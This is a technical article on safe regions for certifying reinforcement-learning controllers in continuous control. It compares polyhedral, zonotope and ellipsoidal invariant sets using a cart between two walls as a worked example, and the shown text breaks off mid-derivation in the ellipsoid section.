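# Safe regions for reinforcement learning in continuous control: polyhedra, ellipsoids and barrier functions compared

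## What a safe region is and how it certifies a controller

In control engineering, a safe region is a set of states in which a controller can keep a machine for as long as it runs, without breaking the limits its designer has set. A state is the list of numbers that, together with the control input, determine what the machine does next. For a car on a straight road, these numbers are its position and speed. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published a theorem on when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set, and control engineers have built on it since.

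Safe regions are now also used to certify controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to control a robot, a vehicle or a power grid. These controllers often work very well, but it is hard to tell from a network's weights whether, for example, a vehicle will brake in time in a situation that did not occur in training. A safe region makes it possible to prove safety without understanding the network, by showing that the actions that reach the machine never take it out of the region.

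### What a reward can enforce

Let time run in steps k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. At each step the machine is in a state sₖ, the controller applies an input uₖ, and the dynamics f give the next state:

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, uₖ)

In continuous control, states and inputs are vectors of real numbers, such as speeds and torques, so it is impossible to test them all one by one. A policy π maps the current state to an input (or to a probability distribution over inputs). Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward r(s₀, u₀) + γ r(s₁, u₁) + γ² r(s₂, u₂) + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

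Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever such a policy breaks a limit does not guarantee safety, because the policy maximises expected reward and can accept a rare disaster in exchange for a frequent gain. Suppose a shortcut past an obstacle adds 2 units of reward on average but ends in a collision once in a hundred runs, and the penalty for a collision is 100. The expected penalty is 1, so the best policy takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 1,000, the best policy declines that shortcut but still accepts one with the same gain that fails once in a thousand runs.

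*CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, explains why increasing the penalty coefficient may not be enough to enforce the constraints. With a smooth penalty, such as a quadratic one, the penalised problem typically matches the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity. Certain non-smooth penalties match it at a finite coefficient, under extra conditions, but large coefficients make the training gradients noisy. The trained policy also differs from the best one. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that a learned approximation is not guaranteed to respect the constraints, especially in states unlike those in its training data.

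A more refined method adjusts the penalty coefficient, now called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. It raises the multiplier while violations exceed a budget and lowers it when they fall below. This still does not prove safety, because the multiplier constrains the average violation and not the violation at each step, as *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) notes in a case study of heating and ventilation control.

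*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of imposing the same safety condition on policies trained for a simulated pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a planar quadrotor. One version used a Lagrange multiplier to penalise breaches of the condition. The other used a hard override, which replaced any action predicted to breach the condition with the action of a simple backup controller. The penalised policies had hard-violation rates of up to 35%, even at their best checkpoints. They also did worse at the task of going as long as possible between control updates, with intervals 21 to 52% shorter.

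Penalties do usually lower the number of violations as training goes on, and they need no model of the system, as Krasowski (2024) observes in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*. This suits tasks where a violation is a nuisance and not a catastrophe. But penalties don't prove that a controller is safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods, and its entry for reinforcement learning without a model is "none intrinsic".

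### A cart between two walls

A cart on a straight track with a wall at each end shows what a proof has to deal with. The cart's state is its position x and velocity v, and the controller chooses its acceleration u, so x changes at rate v and v changes at rate u. The cart must stay between the walls, |x| ≤ 1, and its motor and brakes limit its acceleration to |u| ≤ 1. Control engineers call this system the double integrator, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses it with a single wall to make the same point.

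The constraint set contains the states that the designer allows. For the cart, these are all pairs (x, v) with |x| ≤ 1, at any velocity. A cart in the middle of the track, at x = 0, moving right at v = 1.5, satisfies the constraint but cannot avoid hitting the wall at x = 1. Under full braking, u = −1, a cart at speed v takes time v to stop and covers a distance of v²/2, since its average speed on the way is v/2. From v = 1.5 the stopping distance is 1.125, but the wall is only 1 away, so the cart hits it after one unit of time, still moving at 0.5. No other input can prevent this, because full braking already keeps the cart as far left as possible at every later moment.

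The same calculation sorts every state. A cart moving right can stop in time exactly when its position plus its braking distance does not pass the wall, and a cart moving left faces the mirror image:

- for v ≥ 0: x + v²/2 ≤ 1, with x ≥ −1
- for v ≤ 0: −x + v²/2 ≤ 1, with x ≤ 1

These conditions describe the cart's true safe region exactly. The cart can brake to a stop between the walls from any state that satisfies them, and then stay there with u = 0. It will hit a wall from any other state in the constraint set, whatever the controller does.

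In a plot with x across and v upwards, the region looks like a slanted leaf bounded by two parabolic arcs and two vertical edges. Its sharp tips are at (−1, 2) and (1, −2), where the cart starts at one wall at speed 2 and needs the whole track to stop. In the upper half, the allowed positions at velocity v run from −1 to 1 − v²/2, a width of 2 − v²/2. Integrating this width from v = 0 to v = 2, where it reaches zero, gives an area of 4 − 4/3 = 8/3. The lower half has the same area, so the total is 16/3, or about 5.33.

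The rectangle of all states with |x| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 2 has area 8. In a third of that area, no control action can keep the machine from hitting a wall, and the same is true of every state with speed above 2. A controller that uses only the distance to the wall therefore fails to detect many unsafe states, even on a machine this simple.

### Staying inside, one step at a time

A set of states is control-invariant if, from each state in it, some admissible input keeps the next state in the set. The cart's region is one example. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) uses this discrete-time definition; in continuous time, some input must keep the whole later trajectory in the set. A safe region is a control-invariant set that lies inside the constraint set and is used to certify a controller.

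For a state in the safe region, the safe action set contains the inputs that keep the next state in the region. Control invariance means precisely that this set is never empty. On the cart, suppose the controller picks a new acceleration every 0.1 units of time and holds it in between. If E stands for x + v²/2, a step of length τ with acceleration u changes E to

E + (1 + u) τ (v + uτ/2)

as long as the cart is still moving right. At x = 0.4 and v = 1, E equals 0.9. Coasting, u = 0, brings it to exactly 1, and any positive acceleration pushes it over, so the safe action set is −1 ≤ u ≤ 0. If the cart does coast, it arrives at x = 0.5 with its speed unchanged, and there the safe action set has shrunk to the single input u = −1. Full braking leaves E unchanged, which is why it always remains available.

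A short induction proves that such a region certifies a controller. Suppose the machine starts in the safe region and the controller always applies an input from the current safe action set. If the state is in the region at step k, its safe action set contains at least one input, and by the definition of that set, applying any input from it keeps the state in the region at step k + 1. Since the state starts in the region, it is there at every step. The region lies inside the constraint set, so the machine never breaks its limits.

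This argument does not depend on the length of the trajectory, the reward, or how the policy chose its action, so a check that looks one step ahead covers a run of any length. The region is therefore a certificate, meaning an object whose checkable properties prove that trajectories stay safe. The proof holds only if the machine starts inside the region and f predicts the next state correctly, or at least gives a set containing every state that disturbances could produce.

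A system can have many control-invariant sets. For the cart, the states at rest, v = 0 with |x| ≤ 1, form one, since u = 0 keeps the cart where it is. This set is a sound certificate but almost useless, because it includes no state in which the cart is moving. The maximal control-invariant set is the largest one that fits inside the constraint set. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) defines it as the union of all control-invariant sets within the constraint set. This union is also control-invariant, because each state in it belongs to one of those sets, so some input keeps the next state in that set and therefore in the union.

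No certified region, whether bounded by a polygon, an ellipse or a barrier function, can extend beyond the maximal set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this by contradiction. Suppose some policy could keep the machine safe forever from a state outside the maximal set. Under that policy, the machine would never leave the set of states from which the policy succeeds, so that set would be control-invariant. Adding it to the maximal set would make a larger control-invariant set, which cannot exist. For the cart, the maximal set is the leaf of area 16/3. It is the baseline for measuring conservatism, the share of truly safe states or trajectories that a certificate fails to cover.

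### Why looking ahead is not enough

An alternative to a safe region is a finite-horizon certificate, which proves that some plan respects the constraints for the next N steps. That is enough if the task ends within those steps. If the machine keeps running, the certificate can hold even in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. The cart from the earlier example, at x = 0 and v = 1.5, passes the check over a window of 0.9 units of time, because under full braking it stays within the constraints and ends the window at x = 0.945, but it hits the wall 0.1 units of time later.

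A longer window would catch this. For the cart, a window of 2 is always long enough, because under full braking any doomed cart still on the track hits a wall sooner than that. But that figure comes from the same braking calculation that gave the safe region, and nobody has that calculation for a complicated machine. Derajić adds that planning takes more computation as the horizon grows, and that a finite horizon alone never certifies safety for all future time.

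The standard fix is to require the plan to end inside a control-invariant set, which may be quite small. For the cart, the plan only has to end with the cart at rest between the walls. The plan keeps the cart safe until then, and by induction the cart can stay safe from that point on.

### Three uses with a learned policy

An engineer can put a safe region to work while the policy runs, after its training, or during its training.

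While the policy runs, a safety filter checks whether each proposed action is in the safe action set and replaces any that isn't with a nearby action that is. If the policy outputs u = 0.7 at x = 0.4 and v = 1, the filter applies u = 0 instead. The filter works with any policy, even an untrained one. Oh and colleagues tested this on two simulated driving tasks, with five random seeds each. A filter that simulated a fallback manoeuvre to a standstill before accepting an action had no violations throughout training. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of the safe region had some, though fewer than the two unfiltered methods. Those violations are a warning that a learned approximation of a control-invariant set may not itself be control-invariant, as the induction requires.

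Verification after training is more demanding, but if it succeeds, no further safety checks are needed at run time. The engineer must prove that the policy's own action lies in the safe action set for every state in the region. The induction then applies to the policy alone. Krasowski considers this infeasible for many autonomous driving tasks, because the proof must cover every admissible state and each policy update requires a new proof. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because the policy may leave this particular region and still never hit anything.

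Building the constraint into training usually means placing the filter between the policy and the simulator, so that the policy learns from the consequences of the filtered actions. The heating and ventilation study does this by treating the filter's correction as part of the environment and leaving the reward unchanged. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the main reason for doing this. A policy trained without a safeguard may come to rely on unsafe states, and may then perform poorly or fail when the safeguard is added at deployment, because it never learned a safe alternative. For example, a cart that has learned to cross the track at speed 2.5 has not practised crossing it at a speed from which it can stop.

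### Four questions about the description

A few lines of algebra were enough to find the cart's maximal set, but this is rare. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a set as difficult to compute for nonlinear systems with input limits. Most robots and vehicles are such systems, so engineers settle for a region they can describe and check. They may bound it with flat faces, which gives a polyhedron, or with one quadratic function, which gives an ellipsoid. They may also define it by the sign of a more general function, called a barrier function. Or they may write no formula for the region and count a state as safe if a backup controller can bring the machine from there to a small certified region.

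The induction holds for all of these, provided the region is control-invariant. What divides their advocates is the price, and it comes down to four questions:

- Which safe trajectories does the description leave out? For the cart, this starts with how far its area falls short of 16/3.
- What does it cost to prove that a region is control-invariant, and to test an action against it at every step, as the number of state variables grows?
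- What does the description do to learning, when the policy trains behind a filter built on it?
- Does the certificate still hold on a real system, with model errors, disturbances and a controller that acts only at intervals?

The last question matters even for the cart. If its brakes deliver 0.9 instead of 1, a cart that leaves the left wall at speed 2 needs a distance of 2.22 to stop, but the track is only 2 long.

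## Polyhedra: regions bounded by flat faces

A polyhedron is the set of states that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. Each inequality keeps the states on one side of a flat boundary. A bounded polyhedron is called a polytope, which is a convex polygon in two dimensions and a solid such as a cube or a pyramid in three.

The survey *Polyhedral control design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2025) gives two reasons to use polyhedral regions. First, polyhedra can approximate any bounded convex region to any desired accuracy. (A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) Second, the computations use linear programming, which maximises a linear function under linear inequalities, and related kinds of convex optimisation, all of which scale well. Houska and colleagues say these tools can handle polyhedra with thousands or even millions of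 faces and corners. However, the number of faces needed for a given accuracy generally grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

However, a polytope can lie entirely inside the true safe region and cover most of it without being control-invariant, so a close approximation alone is not a certificate.

### A parallelogram that cannot hold the cart

The cart's true safe region is a leaf-shaped region of area 16/3 with tips at (−1, 2) and (1, −2). A natural first polygon to try inside it is bounded by the two walls, |x| ≤ 1, and two sloping faces, x + v ≤ 1 and x + v ≥ −1. This parallelogram has corners at (1, 0), (−1, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2). It lies inside the leaf because 1 − v is at most 1 − v²/2 for speeds between 0 and 2. Its area is 4, or 75% of the leaf's area.

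From every state in the parallelogram, the cart can stop before it reaches a wall, but it sometimes has to leave the parallelogram to do so. At the corner (−1, 2), it has to brake fully. After braking for half a unit of time, it is at x = −0.125 with v = 1.5, so x + v is 1.375, well outside the parallelogram. It returns only when it stops at x = 1. A safety filter built on this region would have no permitted action at that corner, so the induction fails at its first step.

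The sum x + v changes at rate v + u, which is at least v − 1. On the face x + v = 1, this rate is positive wherever v > 1, so no admissible input can keep the cart inside the region at those points.

Tilting the face fixes this. With x + av ≤ 1 in place of x + v ≤ 1, full braking changes the left-hand side at rate v − a, so the face holds if a is at least as large as every velocity on it. The face runs from (1, 0) to (−1, 2/a), so its highest velocity is 2/a and the condition is 2/a ≤ a, or a ≥ √2. The parallelogram is 2 wide and 2/a tall at every position, so its area is 4/a. At a = √2 the area is 2.83, or 53% of the leaf. With one flat face on each side, the certificate excludes almost half of the safe states and limits the cart's speed to 1.41, where the leaf allows 2.

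### Faces and corners

By a theorem of Minkowski and Weyl, every polytope can be described by either its faces or its vertices. The face description collects the polytope's inequalities into a matrix F and a vector of offsets y, so that the region is the set of states s with Fs ≤ y. For the parallelogram with a = √2, the rows of F are (1, 0), (1, √2) and their negatives, and every offset is 1. The vertex description lists the corners, here (1, 0), (−1, √2), (−1, 0) and (1, −√2), and the region consists of all their weighted averages. For example, the state (0, 0.707) is halfway between (−1, √2) and (1, 0).

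Checking whether a state belongs to the region takes one matrix multiplication if the faces are known, but requires solving a linear program if only the corners are known, to find weights that express the state as a weighted average of the corners. The corners are more useful for proving invariance, as the vertex control theorem below shows. Converting one list into the other can be slow, because a region with few faces can have very many corners.

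The face description also gives the safe action set directly. If the dynamics are linear, so that the next state is As + Bu for fixed matrices A and B, the requirement F(As + Bu) ≤ y is a list of linear inequalities in u. The safe action set is therefore also a polyhedron, and finding the nearest safe action is a small convex problem. For the cart at x = 0 with v = 0.7, again with a new acceleration every 0.1 units of time, the next state satisfies x + √2v ≤ 1 only if u ≤ −0.41. With the true region, any acceleration between −1 and 1 would be safe from this state, so this polygon makes the cart brake long before it has to.

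### Bitsoris's condition for a fixed controller

The simplest case to certify is a controller that is already fixed and linear, so that the next state is As for a single matrix A. Houska and colleagues trace the first exact test for this case to a 1988 paper by Bitsoris. In its general form, the polytope Fs ≤ y is invariant if and only if there is a matrix Z with no negative entries such that

ZF = FA and Zy ≤ y.

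Horváth, Song and Terlaky (2014), in *A Novel Unified Approach to Invariance Conditions for a Linear Dynamical System*, note that Bitsoris considered polytopes symmetric about the origin, and they credit the general form to Hennet.

Such a matrix is enough to keep the state inside the polyhedron. If Fs ≤ y, then F(As) = ZFs ≤ Zy ≤ y, so the next state satisfies the same inequalities. The step ZFs ≤ Zy requires the entries of Z to be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

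On the cart, the controller u = −v/√2 brakes in proportion to speed. Holding each input for 0.1 units of time gives, after rounding,

- new x = 0.932 · x + 0.068 · (x + √2v)
- new (x + √2v) = 0.0025 · x + 0.9975 · (x + √2v)

Both right-hand sides are weighted averages of x and x + √2v. If those two numbers lie between −1 and 1, so do their averages, and the cart is still in the parallelogram. The four weights are the entries of Z.

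*Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) uses the duality of linear programs to show the converse, that every invariant polytope has such a matrix. For each face, a linear program finds the largest value that the face's left-hand side can take after one step from anywhere in the polytope. Invariance means that this value never exceeds the face's offset. The program's dual has the same optimal value, and its solution is the row of Z that belongs to that face. Horváth and colleagues turn this into a procedure that solves one small program per face and stops at the first that has no solution, because the polytope is then not invariant.

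### One safe input per corner

A region can be control-invariant even if a particular linear controller fails to keep the state inside it, because some other input may work at each state. There are infinitely many states to check, but Gutman and Cwikel showed in papers of 1986 and 1987 that checking the corners of a polytope is enough for a linear system. The polytope is control-invariant if and only if each corner has an admissible input that keeps the next state in the polytope, a result known as the vertex control theorem.

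The "only if" half is immediate, since the corners are themselves states in the region. For the other half, let p₁, …, pₘ be the corners and u₁, …, uₘ their safe inputs. Any state s in the polytope is a weighted average θ₁p₁ + … + θₘpₘ, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Apply the same average of the inputs, u = θ₁u₁ + … + θₘuₘ. If the admissible inputs form a convex set, u is admissible. Because the dynamics are linear, the next state is

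As + Bu = θ₁(Ap₁ + Bu₁) + … + θₘ(Apₘ + Buₘ).

Every bracket on the right is a point in the polytope. Because the polytope is convex, it also contains the next state, which is a weighted average of these points.

The cart's parallelogram has four corners to check, but by symmetry two are enough. At (−1, √2), full braking (u = −1) for 0.1 units of time brings the cart to (−0.864, 1.314), where x + √2v is 0.995. At (1, 0), the cart is at rest against the wall, and u = 0 keeps it there. The state (0, 0.707) is halfway between these corners, so we average their inputs to get u = −0.5, and x + √2v ends up halfway between 0.995 and 1.

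In *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC*, Villanueva, Müller and Houska (2022) prove a version that also covers disturbances and uncertain matrices. They add the largest push a disturbance can give in each face's direction to the left-hand side of that face's inequality. If A and B are known only to lie in a polytope of matrices, Villanueva, Müller and Houska repeat the check at each corner of that polytope with the same input.

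In continuous time, the test is just as short. Nagumo's theorem requires the state's velocity never to point out of the region at its boundary. Horváth and colleagues show that, for a linear system and a polytope, this holds on the whole boundary if it holds at the corners.

### More faces for the cart

The corner check makes it easy to find out how much extra faces would enlarge the region. Suppose the upper half has k sloping faces on its right-hand side, mirrored in the lower half. Face i has the form x + aᵢv ≤ cᵢ and covers velocities from (i − 1)h to ih. As before, full braking keeps the state from crossing this face if aᵢ is at least ih, the face's highest velocity. A smaller aᵢ makes the region larger, so the best choice is aᵢ = ih.

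Moving up along face i shifts the boundary left by aᵢh = ih². The faces run from the right wall to the left one, a distance of 2, so h²(1 + 2 + … + k) = 2. This gives h = 2/√(k(k + 1)).

Along face i the width of the region falls from 2 − h²i(i − 1)/2 to 2 − h²i(i + 1)/2, with an average of 2 − h²i²/2. Multiplying by the height h and adding up the k strips gives the area of the upper half:

h(2k − h²k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/12) = h(4k − 1)/3

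The simplification uses h²k(k + 1) = 4. The lower half has the same area, so the whole polygon has area

4(4k − 1) / (3√(k(k + 1))).

| Sloping faces per side | Faces in total | Top speed | Area | Share of the true region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 53% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.63 | 3.81 | 71% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.79 | 4.47 | 84% |
| 10 | 22 | 1.91 | 4.96 | 93% |

For k = 1 the formula gives 4/√2, the parallelogram's area. For large k the missing share is close to 3/(4k), so halving it takes about twice as many faces. Equal velocity steps are simple but not quite optimal. With k = 2, moving the joint between the faces from v = 0.82 to 0.67 raises the share covered from 71% to 72%.

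A polygon may need many faces to include a safe state near the boundary. The polygon with four sloping faces per side leaves out x = 0.4, v = 1, where the cart can still coast for one step of 0.1. The polygon with ten per side just includes this state, since its boundary at v = 1 is at x = 0.401.

The larger polygons also need a more flexible controller. The cart must brake fully at the top of each sloping face, so u must be −1 at each of those corners. With three or more sloping faces per side, at least three of these corners are not on one line. A controller of the form u = αx + βv + γ that equals −1 at all three must equal −1 everywhere, including at the mirrored corners, where the cart needs u = +1. Therefore no single linear formula can certify these polygons, but averaging the corner inputs can. Villanueva and colleagues make the general point that corner inputs always fit a linear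 formula with a constant term when the polytope is a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart), but generally don't when it has more corners. This is one reason methods restricted to such formulas can leave out safe states.

### Why finding a polytope is harder than checking one

Both conditions are easy to check for a given polytope, because the only unknowns are the matrix Z in Bitsoris's condition and the corner inputs in the vertex control theorem, and they appear linearly. Usually, though, the engineer is looking for the polytope. The offsets y are then also unknown, so the term Zy multiplies one unknown by another. Searching over corners instead also multiplies unknowns, because the weights and the corners they multiply are both unknown.

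Such products make the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the average of two solutions is also a solution, so a solver that keeps improving its answer eventually reaches the best one. This can fail when unknowns are multiplied together. For example, the pairs p = 4, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 4 both satisfy pq ≤ 1, but their average, p = q = 2, does not. A solver can then stop at a poor region or fail to find one that exists. Houska and colleagues describe a method by Trodden that avoids this problem by using a single linear program. It finds the smallest polytope with given face directions that the system never leaves under a fixed controller, despite disturbances, but a designer who wants to certify as many states as possible needs the largest.

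The difficulty comes from describing regions by a fixed list of face directions, not from invariance itself. If a linear system with convex limits has two convex control-invariant regions, the set of all midpoints between a state in one and a state in the other is also control-invariant, by the same argument as in the corner theorem. This averaged region can have faces that neither original had. For example, averaging a square with the same square turned by 45 degrees gives an octagon. Averaging the offsets for a fixed list of face directions can produce a polytope larger than the averaged region, and this larger polytope is not guaranteed to be invariant.

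Villanueva and colleagues avoid this mismatch by fixing the arrangement of the faces in advance. They developed the idea for tube model predictive control, a planning method that predicts a sequence of sets instead of a single trajectory. The engineer chooses the face directions F and which faces meet at each corner. Only the offsets y remain free, so each face can slide inwards or outwards but cannot turn. As long as the same faces meet at corner i, its position is a linear function of the offsets, Vᵢy. The offsets preserve the arrangement exactly when Ey ≤ 0, where E is a matrix the engineer computes beforehand. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Periodic Operation* (2025) describes these inequalities as preserving which faces are neighbours.

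With face and vertex descriptions tied together in this way, the search for a control-invariant polytope is a search for offsets y and corner inputs uᵢ such that, at every corner i,

F(AVᵢy + Buᵢ) ≤ y and Ey ≤ 0,

with every input admissible and every corner in the constraint set. No unknown multiplies another, so the problem is convex. Within the chosen arrangement the condition is also exact, which means that it accepts every control-invariant polytope and no others. Houska and colleagues add that the n-th root of the volume, where n is the number of state variables, is a concave function of the offsets. One convex optimisation can therefore find the largest region of the chosen kind.

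The cart's first parallelogram makes a good test. Keep its face directions, add a speed limit, and leave the offsets open: |x| ≤ y₁, |x + v| ≤ y₂ and |v| ≤ y₃. The six faces keep their arrangement as long as none of the three offsets exceeds the sum of the other two. Three corners are at (y₁, y₂ − y₁), (y₂ − y₃, y₃) and (−y₁, y₃), and the other three mirror them. In continuous time, the corners impose the following:

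- At (y₁, y₂ − y₁) the cart must not move further right, so y₂ ≤ y₁.
- At (y₂ − y₃, y₃) the sum x + v must not grow, so y₃ + u ≤ 0 for some u ≥ −1, which requires y₃ ≤ 1.
- At (−y₁, y₃) the cart is moving away from the left wall and only has to avoid speeding up, which u = 0 achieves.

The walls add the constraint y₁ ≤ 1. The largest solution sets all three offsets to 1, which gives the original parallelogram with its tips cut off at speed 1. Its area is 3, or 56% of the leaf's area.

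But the polygon with k = 2 also has six faces and covers 71%. The search could not find it because its faces point in different directions from those the search started with. The convex problem gives the best offsets for a given set of directions, but finding good directions is a separate problem. *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection* (2025) calls constructing a suitable arrangement non-trivial. If the convex problem has no solution, Villanueva and colleagues suggest adding face directions and trying again.

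In the plane, fixing the arrangement excludes no polygon with the chosen face directions, because any such polygon can be written with offsets that satisfy Ey ≤ 0. In three dimensions, it rules out some shapes. Villanueva and colleagues show a polytope with seven faces that has nine corners when one offset is 3 and ten when that offset is 2.5. *Control Lyapunov function design via configuration-constrained polyhedral computing* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2026) applies the same technique to another control design problem, finding functions that bound the future cost of running a linear system and whose level sets are safe regions.

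### Working backwards to the maximal set

Another method aims to find the maximal control-invariant set without fixing the faces in advance. It starts from the constraint set and keeps only the states from which some admissible input leads back into that set. The next round keeps only the states from which some admissible input leads into the smaller set, and so on. If a round removes no states, the remaining set is the maximal one. For a linear system with polyhedral limits, each round produces another polyhedron. The pairs of state and input that satisfy F(As + Bu) ≤ y form a polyhedron, and eliminating u projects it onto the state space. Each round can add faces, so the description tends to grow.

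Suppose the cart's controller acts every 0.5 units of time and must respect the walls at those instants. After n rounds, the sloping faces on the right are

x + sv ≤ 1 + s²/2, for s = 0.5, 1, …, 0.5n.

Each one requires that a cart braking fully for time s has not passed the wall, and each touches the curved edge of the leaf from outside, at v = s. The area falls from 9 after one round to 5.94 after two, 5.42 after three and 5.375 after four, then stops changing. The small excess over 16/3 consists of states from which the cart crosses a wall only between two control instants.

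Stopping early is unsafe because the set can still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable. One such state, x = 0, v = 1.5, remains after two rounds and drops out in the third. Fiacchini and Alamir (2017), in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, warn that these shrinking sets are not in general control-invariant, and that for systems with a control input the process may never finish. If the constraints are bounded, the sets converge to the maximal control-invariant set from outside, so each set along the way contains it.

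If the iteration starts from a set that is already control-invariant, the set grows instead of shrinking. It gains the states that can reach the starting set in one step, then two steps, and so on. Each result is a valid certificate, so the engineer can stop after any round and still have a safe region. For the cart, the iteration can start from the states at rest between the walls. One round adds the states from which the cart can stop within 0.5 units of time, which gives a region with an area of 1.94, or 36% of the leaf.

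Fiacchini and Alamir propose a variant that does not need an initial invariant set. They take any bounded convex set around the origin and find the states that can reach it in one step, two steps and so on, up to N. They then take the convex hull of these sets, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. If the hull also contains the starting set, it is control-invariant, and it remains so when shrunk to fit inside the constraint set. They test the containment with a linear program, without listing the faces of the sets.

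### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a polytope built by adding line segments. It consists of every point c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ with each λ between −1 and 1, where c is the centre and the vectors g₁, …, gₘ are called generators. It is symmetric about c. The cart's parallelogram with a = √2 is centred at the origin and has two generators, (1, −0.707) and (0, 0.707). In the plane every centrally symmetric polygon is a zonotope, so the larger polygons in the table are zonotopes too, with k + 1 generators each.

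Zonotopes are convenient because the operations of linear control act on their generators one by one. Applying a matrix A to a zonotope multiplies its centre and each generator by A. Adding a disturbance that ranges over a second zonotope appends that zonotope's generators to the list. An engineer can therefore compute the set of states that a linear system could reach after one step without finding its faces or corners, although the list of generators grows with each step.

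Zonotopes also simplify the search for invariant regions. Houska and colleagues point out that stretching or shrinking the generators does not change which combinations of plus and minus signs give the corners. The corner positions are therefore linear in the scaling factors, and the corner condition becomes convex without the extra inequalities Ey ≤ 0.

Unlike polyhedra in general, zonotopes in three or more dimensions cannot approximate every convex region, or even every centrally symmetric one, however many generators they use. The survey's example is the octahedron. No zonotope fits between an octahedron and a copy of it enlarged by a factor of less than 3/2, and the smallest possible factor grows without limit in higher dimensions. Intersections are also awkward, because cutting a zonotope with a flat face usually leaves a region that is no longer symmetric and so is not a zonotope.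 Constrained zonotopes allow such cuts by adding linear equations between the coefficients λ, but they are less simple.

### Linear dynamics and convex regions

The case for polytopes depends on linearity, because the corner argument works only if the next state of an average is the average of the next states. In a nonlinear system, every corner can move to a safe state while a point in the middle moves to an unsafe one. For example, if a single variable x becomes 2 − 2x² at the next step, both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 move to 0, but the midpoint moves from 0 to 2, which is outside the interval.

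One remedy is to linearise the dynamics and treat the error as a disturbance or as uncertainty in A and B. The guarantee then holds if the bound on the error is correct, but a loose bound makes the certified region smaller. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) works with the nonlinear dynamics more directly, extending the corner condition to systems whose dynamics are the difference of two convex functions. For these systems the condition is sufficient but no longer necessary, so a region may fail the test even if every state in it has a safe input, because those inputs need not be averages of corner inputs.

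Requiring convexity, by contrast, excludes no safe states when the dynamics are linear and the limits on states and inputs are convex. The averaging argument then shows that the convex hull of any control-invariant set is also control-invariant, so the maximal set must be convex, as the cart's leaf is. An obstacle in the middle of the workspace makes the state limits non-convex. A vehicle can pass a pillar on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes runs into the pillar. A single polytope can therefore cover only one side. An engineer can cover both by joining several polytopes into a union, but this gives up the convexity that the fast computations depend on.

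## Ellipsoids: regions bounded by one quadratic function

An ellipsoid centred at the origin is the set of states s with sᵀPs ≤ 1. The matrix P is symmetric and positive definite, meaning sᵀPs is positive for every s except 0. In two dimensions the region is an ellipse. For the cart, with s = (x, v), the condition is p₁x² + 2p₂xv + p₃v² ≤ 1, so the three numbers p₁, p₂ and p₃ determine the region.

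Describing an ellipsoid with a fixed center in n dimensions takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers, or 78 for a quadrotor model with 12 state variables. A box in 12 dimensions has 24 faces but 4,096 corners, and the vertex control theorem requires a safe input at each corner. An ellipsoid has no corners, and testing whether a state belongs to it takes one evaluation of a quadratic function. Finding a good ellipsoid is also easier than finding a good polytope, because the engineer does not have to choose face directions first.

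### An ellipse from any stabilising controller

A linear controller u = Ks is stabilising if it brings the state back to 0 from any starting point, ignoring all limits. By a theorem of Lyapunov, every such controller comes with ellipsoids. In continuous time the state changes at rate As + Bu. Pick any positive definite matrix M and solve the linear equations

(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) = −M

for P. The solution is positive definite, and sᵀPs falls at rate sᵀMs, so the state never crosses a level of this function outwards.

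For the cart, with u = −x − v and M the identity matrix, the equations give the function 1.5x² + xv + v², which falls at rate x² + v². The ellipse must stay within the wall limit |x| ≤ 1 and the motor limit |x + v| ≤ 1, so the largest possible level is 5/6. This ellipse has area 2.34, which is 44% of the leaf's area.

A different M gives a larger ellipse with the same controller. The function 2x² + 2xv + v² changes at rate −2x², so the cart also stays in the ellipse where the function is at most 1. This ellipse satisfies both limits and has area π, or 59% of the leaf. The simpler controller u = −x gives a safe region of the same area. It keeps x² + v² constant, so the cart stays in the unit disc, where |u| = |x| is at most 1.

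### The conditions as matrix inequalities

To find the best ellipsoid, the engineer has to search over P and K together. Under u = Ks, the ellipsoid is invariant if

(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) ⪯ 0,

where M ⪯ 0 means that sᵀMs ≤ 0 for every s. With K fixed, this is a linear matrix inequality, because the unknown P enters linearly. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, handles such constraints. With K unknown as well, the term PBK multiplies two unknowns, which is the same obstacle that made the search for polytopes hard. Legat and Jungers (2021), in *Geometric control of algebraic systems*, note that problems with such products are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

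Here a change of variables removes the product. Let Q be the inverse of P, and multiply the inequality by Q on both sides. This only replaces s by Qs, so the sign is unaffected. The result is (A + BK)Q + Q(A + BK)ᵀ ⪯ 0, in which K appears only in the product KQ. Calling that product Y gives

AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ⪯ 0,

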